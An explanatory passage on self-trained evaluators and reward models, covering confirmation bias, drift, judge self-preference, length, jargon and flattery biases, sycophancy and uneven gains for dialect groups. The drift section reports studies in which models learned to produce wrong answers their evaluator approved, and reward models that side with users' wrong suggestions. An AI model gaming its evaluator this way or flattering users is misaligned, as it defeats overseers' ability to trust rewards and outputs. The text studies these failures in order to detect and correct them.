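In principle, centring can discard information about absolute quality. Prompt A's scores of 101 and 100 might mean that both answers are excellent, but centring would still push one of them below 0. It treats the midpoint of every pair as equally good, whether a person chose between two strong answers or two weak ones. The pseudo-labels therefore predict whether an answer would win a typical comparison, not how good it is in absolute terms.

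The evidence for the mechanism is also uneven. On HelpSteer2, centring raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of the pseudo-labels by about 2 points. On the summaries, a similar check showed no clear change, even though the unlabelled answers helped most there. The confidence threshold, τ, mattered surprisingly little. In one HelpSteer2 setting, raising it from 0.5, which leaves out almost nothing, to 0.9 changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

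In the test closest to chatbot evaluation, with 38 active Chatbot Arena users, PerSPL reached 83.0% for users included in the main training and 81.0% for new users. The strongest competing method reached 81.3% and 78.4%.

### Answers from unfamiliar generators

A developer usually wants to evaluate new chatbots, whose answers may differ from those in the labelled pairs. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by keeping the labelled pairs fixed and replacing more and more of the unlabelled answers with answers from two other language models. They deliberately flipped 20% of the labels because accuracy was otherwise too high to leave much room for improvement.

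| Share of unlabelled answers from unfamiliar models | Gain over labelled pairs alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 points |
| 25% | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 0.7 points |

The gain shrank by almost four fifths, but even the last confidence interval, from 0.1 to 1.2 points, lies above zero. However, the change of generator was fairly mild, because the unfamiliar models, GPT-4 Turbo and Command R+, were chat assistants from the same period as familiar ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The users were also simulated from the scores of other reward models, so the experiment measured how well PerSPL predicted those scores, not people's choices.

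## How an evaluator comes to repeat its own errors

A model that trains on its own wrong label becomes more confident in the mistake. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Suppose an evaluator sorts replies into good and bad and keeps pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.90. In the push-up conversation, "Time me" is a short but perfectly good answer to the doubter. The process could go like this (the numbers are invented):

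1. The evaluator gives "Time me" a 0.92 probability of being bad. This passes the threshold, so the reply enters the training data as a bad one.
2. The student fits the label, and the probability rises to 0.98.
3. Predictions for similar replies move too. For "Watch me", another good reply, the probability of being bad rises from 0.86 to 0.93.
4. In the next round, "Watch me" also passes the threshold with a wrong label, and the student trains on both.

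Qin, Zhan and colleagues (2023) call this a vicious circle in *FlexSSL*. They add that mistakes in the human labels make it worse, because the first model then makes more errors.

A growing number of labels above the confidence threshold doesn't prove that an evaluator is repeating its own errors, because an evaluator that is improving also becomes more confident. In SSRM, more pairs passed the threshold in later rounds, and the reward model's average accuracy rose.

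### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied the problem in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained a network briefly on the human labels and then on all the images. After every pass through the data, they replaced the pseudo-labels with the network's latest predictions. They used soft pseudo-labels and no confidence threshold. During training, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions.

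The researchers tried two remedies. One was to put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100. The other was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. These are the error rates on validation images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 human labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 human labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels, no remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
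| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 4,000 human labels on CIFAR-10, even plain pseudo-labelling was useful, since the same network had an error rate of 19.3% when it trained on the human labels alone. With 500, it was apparently harmful: the error rate was 52.4%, compared with 43.6% for the human labels alone. (The comparison is rough, because the figures for human labels alone come from test images and a slightly different training set-up.)

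The damage can begin abruptly as human labels become scarce. Wen and colleagues trained FlexMatch on an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The final accuracy of the pseudo-labels was almost the same with 20, 10 or 5 human labels per class, but much lower with 2. On CIFAR-10, the model's own accuracy also fell sharply when there were fewer than a certain number of labels. In another test on the crescents, the researchers added better pseudo-labels for five passes through the data, which helped more the earlier they did it.

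These experiments used images and artificial points, so their numbers don't carry over to evaluators. An evaluator built on a pretrained language model might need fewer labels, or more if quality is harder to recognise than an object in a picture. But the same kind of collapse can happen with text, as it did when FlexMatch was trained with only four labelled film reviews.

### Scattered and systematic errors

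Which replies get wrong pseudo-labels matters more than what share of them do. Suppose two teachers each label 10,000 replies, of which 5,000 are good, and each gets 1,000 labels wrong. The good replies include 1,250 short correct answers like "Time me". The first teacher makes errors at random, so it mislabels 10% of every kind of reply. The second teacher marks 1,000 of the short correct answers as bad and labels every other reply correctly.

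Suppose also that the student can recognise a short correct answer but can't tell which of them the teacher mislabelled. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the student's prediction for these answers equals the share that the teacher labelled good:

| | Scattered errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels among the 1,250 short correct answers | 125 | 1,000 |
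| Student's probability that a short correct answer is good | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Student's wrong verdicts, with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 | 1,250 |

The first student averages out the errors and becomes better than its teacher. The second student learns the error as a rule and applies it even to the 250 short answers its teacher judged correctly. More unlabelled data of the same kind would not help, because four fifths of the new labels for short correct answers would also be wrong.

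A confidence threshold can make systematic errors worse. If the teacher assigns high confidence to its 1,000 wrong labels and low confidence to the 250 right ones, the filter removes only the right ones. The student then learns to rate short correct answers as almost certainly bad.

In practice, teacher models make mostly systematic errors. A teacher computes its label from the text, so it tends to make the same mistake on similar replies, whereas a tired human rater's mistakes are closer to random. Random errors can also do harm if the student memorises individual labels, as large networks can.

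### When self-training corrects errors

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that a student can correct its teacher's errors if good neighbours sufficiently outnumber bad ones. Two replies are neighbours if small changes can turn both into the same or nearly the same text.

If the teacher labels nine of ten neighbouring replies correctly and one wrongly, a student trained for consistency still has to give all ten the same class. The right class matches nine of the pseudo-labels and the wrong class matches only one, so the student fits the pseudo-labels best by giving all ten replies the right class, including the one the teacher mislabelled.

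The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Teacher accuracy:** the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class.
- **Expansion:** within a class, any set of examples no larger than the teacher's worst share of errors has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. Wrong labels then have enough correctly labelled neighbours to outvote them.
- **Separation:** alterations rarely turn an example of one class into an example of another. The share of examples for which this can happen is μ.

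The student must also minimise a particular combination of two losses over all possible examples, one for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels and one for changing its prediction under an alteration. Its error rate then satisfies

student's error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × teacher's error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ,

where c is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the teacher's worst error rate in any class, whichever is smaller.

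If the teacher mislabels 10% of every class and the expansion factor is 5, the student's error is at most 5% when μ is 0, 7.5% when μ is 1%, and 10% when μ is 2%. At 2%, the theorem therefore no longer guarantees any improvement over the teacher.

The second teacher in the example above meets the accuracy condition, because its 1,000 errors are only 20% of the 5,000 good replies, but it fails the expansion condition. If short answers are neighbours only of other short answers, the neighbourhood of the 1,000 mislabelled replies contains 1,250 replies, only 1.25 times as many. Wrong labels outnumber right ones there by four to one, so consistency spreads the error to the other 250 replies.

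### Do chatbot replies meet these conditions?

An evaluator can meet the accuracy condition, at least on familiar conversations. DEB missed more than a third of adversarial replies when its only bad training examples were random replies, but fewer than a third once its training data included 500 adversarial replies. The error rate could be higher in a new domain, and a developer needs human labels from that domain to measure it.

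The expansion assumption is more doubtful. The Stanford AI Lab notes in its explanation of the theorem that the assumptions may fail when a large class consists of smaller groups with few connections between them. Good replies are probably such a class. A joke, a factual answer and a sympathetic question can all be good replies to the same message, but no paraphrase turns one into another. An alteration that lengthens a reply without changing its meaning would connect some of these groups. For instance, "Time me" could become "Go on, time me if you don't believe it." Wei and colleagues supported their assumption with computer-generated images, which they could search for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. Qin and colleagues point out that alterations designed for images don't carry over directly to other kinds of data.

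Separation is the hardest condition to meet, since changing one word can turn a good reply into a bad one. Careful paraphrase keeps μ low but connects fewer replies than stronger alterations. With ratings from 1 to 5, there may be no gap between classes, because many replies lie between a 3 and a 4. The theorem also assumes that every example has one correct class, but people often disagree about how to rate a reply.

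Self-training can still improve a dialogue evaluator when the theorem's conditions are not met, because they are sufficient for improvement but not necessary. The students in *MDD-Eval* and *PoE* did outperform the models that labelled their data. However, the theorem does not guarantee that an evaluator will improve, and errors are most likely to survive in groups of similar replies that the teacher mostly gets wrong.

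### One round or many

Both students learned from labels that another model gave once, before training began. Such a student can inherit errors and extend them, as in the example with short answers, but it can't drift over rounds because its own predictions never become labels.

Repeated rounds of self-training can reinforce an evaluator's errors. In SSRM, the model labels the pairs it trains on in the next round, so it can repeat an error with higher confidence. FixMatch relabels its data at every training step. Self-Taught Evaluators also runs for several rounds, but its judge never changes which response counts as better.

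In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) call the spread of errors from round to round a main challenge of self-training. They trained their reward model for three rounds, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. They took a majority vote over several predictions for each pair, discarded labels with low confidence, and removed malformed explanations. Using new pairs keeps the model from repeatedly relabelling the same examples, but the old pseudo-labels, including any wrong ones, stay in the training data. The majority vote mostly removes scattered errors and does not catch a mistake that the model makes in every prediction.

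The finished model scored 10.1 points higher on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, than an ordinary reward model built on the same LLM. But it started with a million labelled pairs, so its first pseudo-labels were probably much better than those of a model that starts with a few hundred.

### Evidence that evaluators drift

To demonstrate drift, researchers have to compare an evaluator with human judgement after each round and find that agreement falls. Such direct evidence is scarce. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists amplifying initial biases as a risk of Self-Taught Evaluators, but the evaluator's agreement with people on MT-Bench levelled off rather than falling.

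The clearest sign of drift comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiments with ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the labels on which the model's two internal evaluators agreed became less accurate from round to round. The chatbot's win rate peaked at 26.7% and fell to 24.0% by the third round. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a chatbot trained by ordinary self-rewarding peaked after four rounds. But win rates measure the chatbot, which can stop improving for reasons unrelated to its judge.

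An evaluator's average score can also rise while its score in one area falls. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own majority votes, its average over five benchmarks rose by 0.8 points, but its score on RMB, the one covering 49 kinds of real-world task, fell from 78.8% to 74.2%. Reinforcement learning on human labels lowered the RMB score by only 0.6 points, so the self-made labels probably caused most of the drop. The scores are only from before and after training, so they don't show whether the loss grew over time.

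Two studies from 2026 document a related failure, in which a model learns to write answers that its evaluator overrates. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a model trained on its own evaluations of its solutions to reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose at first, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved.

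Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics with their reasoning suppressed. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, so the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved rose from at least 52% to at least 74%. An evaluator's error rate can thus rise because the answers change, even if the evaluator itself gets no worse.

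Such failures are easy to detect in mathematics because each problem has a correct answer. A similar decline in judging tone or helpfulness could go unnoticed until people rated the responses again. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring drift by checking how consistently a model applies the same written criteria during training, but says the measure still needs testing. This check would also miss an error present from the start.

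### Keeping human labels in every round

The simplest remedy is to keep training on the human labels alongside the pseudo-labels. In Arazo and colleagues' set-up with 500 labels, a batch of 100 images would otherwise contain about one human label, so the pseudo-labels would dominate the loss. The remedy needs no new labels, but the model trains on the same few examples repeatedly. With mixup, 8 and 16 human labels per batch gave similar error rates (13.1% and 13.7%), while 64 raised the error rate to 19.4%.

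SSPO (Lee and colleagues) and PerSPL (Xu and colleagues) use human labels in a similar way for reward models. PerSPL also uses only human labels to fit the curve that turns scores into probabilities, so wrong pseudo-labels can't directly distort the confidence filter.

Even a small share of reliable labels can stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a small language model trained repeatedly on generated text predicted text better when its training data still included 10% of the original data. The paper also reports that models can still degrade if they train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and that in some regression models a mismatch between real and synthetic data leaves an error that never disappears. Similarly, human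 labels from everyday chat might do little to correct an evaluator's pseudo-labels on technical support.

A fixed reference helps only if it reflects human judgement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) mixes a fixed set of scores into every update of a reward model and blocks updates that move the model too far from those scores. Its software-engineering experiments had no human preferences to supply the scores, so the method used zeros, which kept the model close to neutral rather than to people's views. The paper conjectures but does not prove that the whole procedure stabilises without collapsing.

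New human labels are most useful where a wrong pseudo-label would change training most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause of collapse in reasoning models trained on their own answers. When only a limited number of labels could be corrected, choosing examples by their effect on training prevented the collapse, while other ways of choosing did not. Human labels can also be used to estimate and correct a labeller's systematic error, an approach that *ABC-Align* (2026) builds on.

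### Restarting, mixup and a second model

A developer can restart training in each round instead of continuing from the last student's weights. PerSPL restarts from new random weights, and Self-Taught Evaluators restarts from the original Llama model. Restarting discards whatever the last student memorised and any confidence it built up. But the wrong pseudo-labels remain, and the new student can learn the same systematic errors from them. Each round also needs a full training run instead of a short update.

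Mixup combines two examples x₁ and x₂ and their labels y₁ and y₂ in the same random proportion δ:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂,  y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂.

If δ is 0.7, a blend of a good and a bad example has the label "70% good, 30% bad". The model rarely trains on a fully certain label for mixed classes, so it becomes less overconfident. Words are harder to blend than pixels, so an evaluator would have to blend the vectors that represent two replies. Mixup also requires an extra pass over the unblended examples to produce pseudo-labels. It can't correct a systematic error, since a blend of two short answers mislabelled "bad" still has the label "bad".

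Another remedy is to train two models that label data for each other. *CLS* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) started two image networks with the same architecture from different random weights and had them exchange only their most confident labels. With 40 human labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for FixMatch. The exchange accounted for about 1.6 points of the gain, which is within the variation between runs. The rest came from giving uncertain labels less weight and from adding extra labels marking each image's least likely class. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, the exchange added 2.5 points.

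This method works only while the two networks remain different. Yao and colleagues warn that exchanging every label could make the networks converge. They also found that giving too much weight to the other network's labels increased the error rate. Training two networks in parallel takes little extra time but about twice the computation.

Two models can also make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same human labels. In Zhou's experiments, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the trained model produced. Two copies of one evaluator would probably share even more errors.

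### Meta Pseudo Labels

In most teacher–student training, the teacher never learns whether its labels helped. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, train the teacher on the student's results:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
2. The updated student predicts the classes of a batch of human-labelled images.
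3. The teacher's parameters change in the direction that would have given the student a lower loss on the human labels.

If θ_T and θ_S are the parameters of the teacher and the student, the teacher minimises

L_human(θ_S − η∇L_pseudo(θ_T, θ_S)).

The expression in brackets is the student after one step of size η on the teacher's labels. Looking only one step ahead approximates the teacher's effect on the student's entire training, which would take far too much computation to calculate.

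On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for Noisy Student with the same type of network. With human labels for only a tenth of ImageNet, a smaller network reached 73.9%, compared with 68.1% for UDA. The largest run took 11 days on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, partly because both networks had to be in memory at once. A lighter version doesn't need both in memory at once, and reached 86.9% with a smaller network and different unlabelled images.

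The same feedback could be used to train an evaluator, but it would correct only errors that show up on the human-labelled examples. If 720 rated responses include just five short correct answers, a teacher that marks all five as bad increases the student's average loss only slightly. If they include none, the feedback does not directly correct the teacher's error.

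## Biases inherited from the teacher and the data

A self-trained evaluator can inherit systematic errors from its teacher, from the human labels or from the way developers made the training replies. Zhang and colleagues found two likely examples when they examined how the *MDD-Eval* student scored four replies to a conversation about a bus pass. The student gave high scores to "I don't know", which human raters considered inappropriate, and to a reply that mentioned a book store. The second reply made a suggestion, which suited the previous turn, but had little to do with bus passes.

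One conversation can't show how common these errors are, but both have plausible sources in the training data.

### Generic replies and missed topics

The error on "I don't know" probably starts with the human labels. The annotators of DailyDialog++ avoided stock phrases, so the teacher's training data contained few generic replies labelled as bad. The filter for false negatives may then have made the error worse. When a program randomly pairs "I don't know" with a question, the teacher is likely to classify the reply as relevant because it answers so many questions, and the filter then removes the pair. People also say "I don't know" in real conversations, and those replies enter the data as good ones. In the student's training data, the phrase may therefore have been labelled "relevant" almost every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future evaluators should consider how specific a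 reply is.

The book store error more likely comes from the artificial replies. A random reply usually fits neither the topic nor the last turn, so the student can reject it using only the last turn. The student can reject a reply with shuffled words without using the context. Few of the bad replies fit the last turn but miss the topic, so training did little to teach the student to use the earlier turns. The gap-filling method in *PoE*, which takes names and details from a different conversation, should produce more replies of this kind.

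### Replies written by other chatbots

*MDD-Eval* and *PoE* both use DialoGPT and BlenderBot to write good replies. A student could learn to give higher scores to replies in the style of these two chatbots, regardless of their content. Neither paper tests for this bias, so it is an inference from their methods.

MDD-Data draws some of its random replies from the pool of generated ones. This is a partial safeguard, because the chatbots' style then also appears among the bad replies. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe for *PoE*, random replies come from the human conversations instead, so generated replies would appear mostly as good examples.

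The test sets also differ in which systems' replies they include. None of the six in *MDD-Eval* is listed as including replies by DialoGPT or BlenderBot, though two include replies by GPT-2, on which DialoGPT is based. Six of the 16 in *PoE* include replies by one or both. In the two largest of these, the other replies come from GPT-3 and an older recurrent network. If people prefer BlenderBot's replies to the older network's, an evaluator can raise its correlation with human ratings just by recognising which system wrote each reply. Favouritism could therefore improve the test results and go unnoticed until someone used the evaluator on a new chatbot.

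To check whether the evaluator favours replies by DialoGPT and BlenderBot, a developer could take replies that people rated equally and see whether it scores those two models' replies higher than the rest.

### Do LLM judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for LLM judges, which may favour answers they wrote themselves. Such a bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better.

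Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine language models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers. Trained annotators also rated the answers, on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + β × (human score) + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + λ × (1 if a model from the same family wrote it).

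The constant a allows for strict and lenient judges, β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. In the paper's illustration, a is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's 0.40.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were only around 0.02, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so a bonus could still change which model ranked first. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates. However, they depend on the human ratings, so if people overlooked a real strength in a judge's answers, the regression would count the judge's credit for it as favouritism.

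Apparent self-preference may have another explanation. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They had a judge compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

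On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being the better of two answers, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probability was 62.0% and the difference was 19.3 points, so some self-preference was real. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

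Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favor their own choices when writing style is not a factor. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the other models' choices, but most other judges also rated Kimi's choices highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

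The judges scored a set about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the attribution was true. A developer who uses an LLM judge to produce pseudo-labels should therefore leave the source out of the prompt.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names offers no real protection. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

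These results can be reconciled if the medical judges made the same factual errors when judging as when answering. A model that is wrong about a treatment is likely to recommend it in an answer and then approve that answer as a judge, whether or not it recognises the answer as its own. In self-training, the pseudo-labels would then contain the same mistake.

In ordinary self-rewarding training, one model writes and judges all the candidates, so any favouritism towards its own writing applies to them equally. Favouritism affects the labels when a developer pools responses from several chatbots and has one of them label the pool. Using a related model as the judge might not help, which is why *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies favouritism between models of the same family, with judges that never score their own output.

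### Pairs that differ in one feature

A counterfactual pair is two responses that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, such as length. If an evaluator consistently prefers the longer response in such pairs, length is the likely reason.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to test preferences for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery. They made each pair in two steps:

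1. GPT-4o rewrites a response to add the feature, for instance by replacing everyday words with technical ones.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to remove the feature again. The pair consists of the two rewritten versions, so the evaluator can't choose between them just by recognising GPT-4o's rewriting.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge each one. Here is how often four reward models, on average, and the majority of the human judges preferred the response with more of the feature:

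| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

People shared the reward models' seemingly extreme preference for structure. The models' preference for jargon was below 50%, but still more than twice as strong as people's. The human figures for length and jargon have a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, much smaller than the gaps between the models and people.

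LLM judges had a different weakness, a bias toward flattery. They preferred the more flattering response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' rate was close to the human one.

Some of these biases may come from the preference labels. The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, even though people disliked jargon in the counterfactual pairs, possibly because technical terms often appear in knowledgeable answers in ordinary data. A reward model can't easily separate the effects of the terms and the knowledge on preference, so it may learn to reward both.

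A self-trained successor would start with these preferences and use them to label new pairs. It would probably keep them, as Gemma-2B kept its wrong preference on Chat Hard in the SSRM experiments.

### Newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They gave each model a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An unbiased model would pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older model picked it more often when it was wordy, but several newer ones picked it less often, so they could score a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

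Length bias also varies between current evaluators. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three evaluators but not in a fourth, a Skywork model. It warns that an evaluator's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

Fein and colleagues found that the reward models also penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would be rewarded for sounding certain. If the reward model also labelled new pairs, a successor trained on them could learn the same preference.

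To measure sycophancy, the researchers took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggestion. The table shows how often the model then preferred the answer that the user had suggested:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
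| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the first column of figures would be 0% and the second 100%. Even the best model agreed with about a quarter of the wrong suggestions, although it gave the right answer without them.

To look for the kind of favouritism suspected in *PoE*, the researchers also measured how much more typical each response was of one language model than of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. This measure does not separate style from quality, since responses typical of a better model may deserve higher rewards, but the correlations are still a reason to test PoE for favouritism.

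### Removing a known bias

It makes sense to correct a bias in the teacher before it labels anything. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining the reward model:

1. Collect the model's internal vectors for responses with a feature and for otherwise similar responses without it.
2. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** that represents the feature.
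3. Remove that direction from the vector **h** of every new response before the model calculates its reward:

**h**′ = **h** − α(**p**ᵀ**h**)**p**.

With α = 1, the corrected vector has no component along **p**. On RewardBench 2, the length correction reduced the older model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction also worked for expressions of uncertainty, but not for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. The model apparently represents the two kinds of agreement similarly.

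Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took labelled pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, added it to the rejected response and kept the original label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The models' disagreement with people's choices fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness.

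The results for length were weaker. The models chose the longer response about 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error, so they had not become much better at predicting when people wanted a longer answer. For structure and flattery, disagreement rose slightly, also within the margin of error. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so training them to avoid these features risked overcorrection.

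Researchers can build such pairs only for biases they have thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A large language model adds a known bias to the worse response in each pair, and a smaller model, the judge, chooses between the two responses. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice, and the larger model looks for new biases in the explanation. It found, for example, a tendency to overvalue unusual information. *BIASSCOPE* keeps a new bias if adding it to wrong answers raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers.

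Researchers found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. The biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers selected biases that raised errors on JudgeBench and then reported the increase on the same test, so some biases qualified partly by chance. They also report that training on pairs built from these biases made judges less biased.

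### Groups that gain less from self-training

A confidence threshold can put some groups of speakers at a disadvantage. Suppose a teacher has learned mostly from standard English and labels replies in standard English and in a less common dialect (the numbers are invented):

| | Standard English | Less common dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled replies | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share above the threshold | 80% | 30% |
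| Replies kept | 8,000 | 300 |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 5% | 30% |

The dialect's share of the data falls from 9.1% to 3.6% because the teacher is often unsure about it. The remaining labels are also less accurate, because the teacher is sometimes confident but wrong. Balancing the classes would not restore the dialect's share, since it equalises the number of good and bad replies, not the number from each group of speakers.

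Artificial replies could add to the problem. *MDD-Eval* drops words from good replies to make bad ones. In some dialects of English, including African American English, speakers can leave out forms of "to be", as in "He home already." A student trained to reject replies with missing words might reject this one too. Nobody appears to have tested *MDD-Eval* for this, but counterfactual pairs, with the same reply written in African American English and in standard English, would test it directly.

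Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how unevenly different groups gain from semi-supervised learning. Their benefit ratio for a group is

(accuracy after semi-supervised learning − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all the correct labels − accuracy before).

If a group's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and would be 80% with all the correct labels, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is negative if the group's accuracy falls.

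Their theory covers a model that trains on human labels, labels the remaining data once and then trains on everything, much as in *MDD-Eval*. It estimates the benefit ratio by comparing upper limits on the error rate:

estimated benefit ratio = 1 − η/Δ.

Here η is the share of wrong labels in the group's training data, and Δ is how much the limit would fall if the group had correct labels for all its data. With 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, and limits that each hold with 95% probability, Δ is about 0.27. If the first model is wrong on 10% of a group's examples, the estimate is 0.63. At 30%, it is −0.11, so the harm from wrong labels outweighs the benefit of the extra data. Real results can differ because the limits describe a bad case, but the estimates explain why groups with an accurate first model tend to gain more.

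The researchers tested several methods on images and text. One experiment used online comments labelled as toxic or not, which they divided into eight groups by that label and by the race the comment mentioned:

| Labelled comments and balancing | Groups that lost accuracy | Lowest benefit ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 400, labelled data balanced | 2 of 8 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
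| 400, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| 800, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Balancing the groups helped, and doubling the number of human labels helped further, but the results for individual groups were erratic. The benefit ratio for toxic comments that mentioned Black people fell from 0.20 to 0 when the researchers also balanced the unlabelled data. The researchers grouped comments by whom they mentioned, not by who wrote them or in what dialect, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about speakers of less common dialects.

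## Checking and correcting a self-trained evaluator with human labels

An evaluator that repeats its teacher's mistakes gets a perfect score on any test the teacher labelled. Only human labels can reveal those mistakes, and a fairly small set of human labels can also correct the average score the evaluator gives to responses.

### Agreement with pseudo-labels

Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 validation replies as good or bad and gets 1,000 wrong. One student copies every label, and another judges every reply correctly:

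| Student | Agreement with pseudo-labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher | 100% | 90% |
| Judges every reply correctly | 90% | 100% |

In this extreme case, a developer who chooses the student with the higher validation accuracy gets the worse one. In less extreme cases, the validation score is ambiguous. A student that agrees with 95% of this teacher's labels could be right about 85% to 95% of the replies, depending on whether it disagrees with the teacher's correct labels or its mistakes.

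Zhang and colleagues tested PoE every 2,000 training steps on validation pairs that DEB had pseudo-labelled, and kept the version with the highest average accuracy across the five collections. These pairs had also passed the confidence filter, so many of the hardest replies were missing. Choosing the version this way did no obvious harm, since PoE agreed with human ratings better than DEB did. Testing on pseudo-labels can reveal a failed training run, but not an error that the student shares with its labeller.

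### PoE's few-shot test

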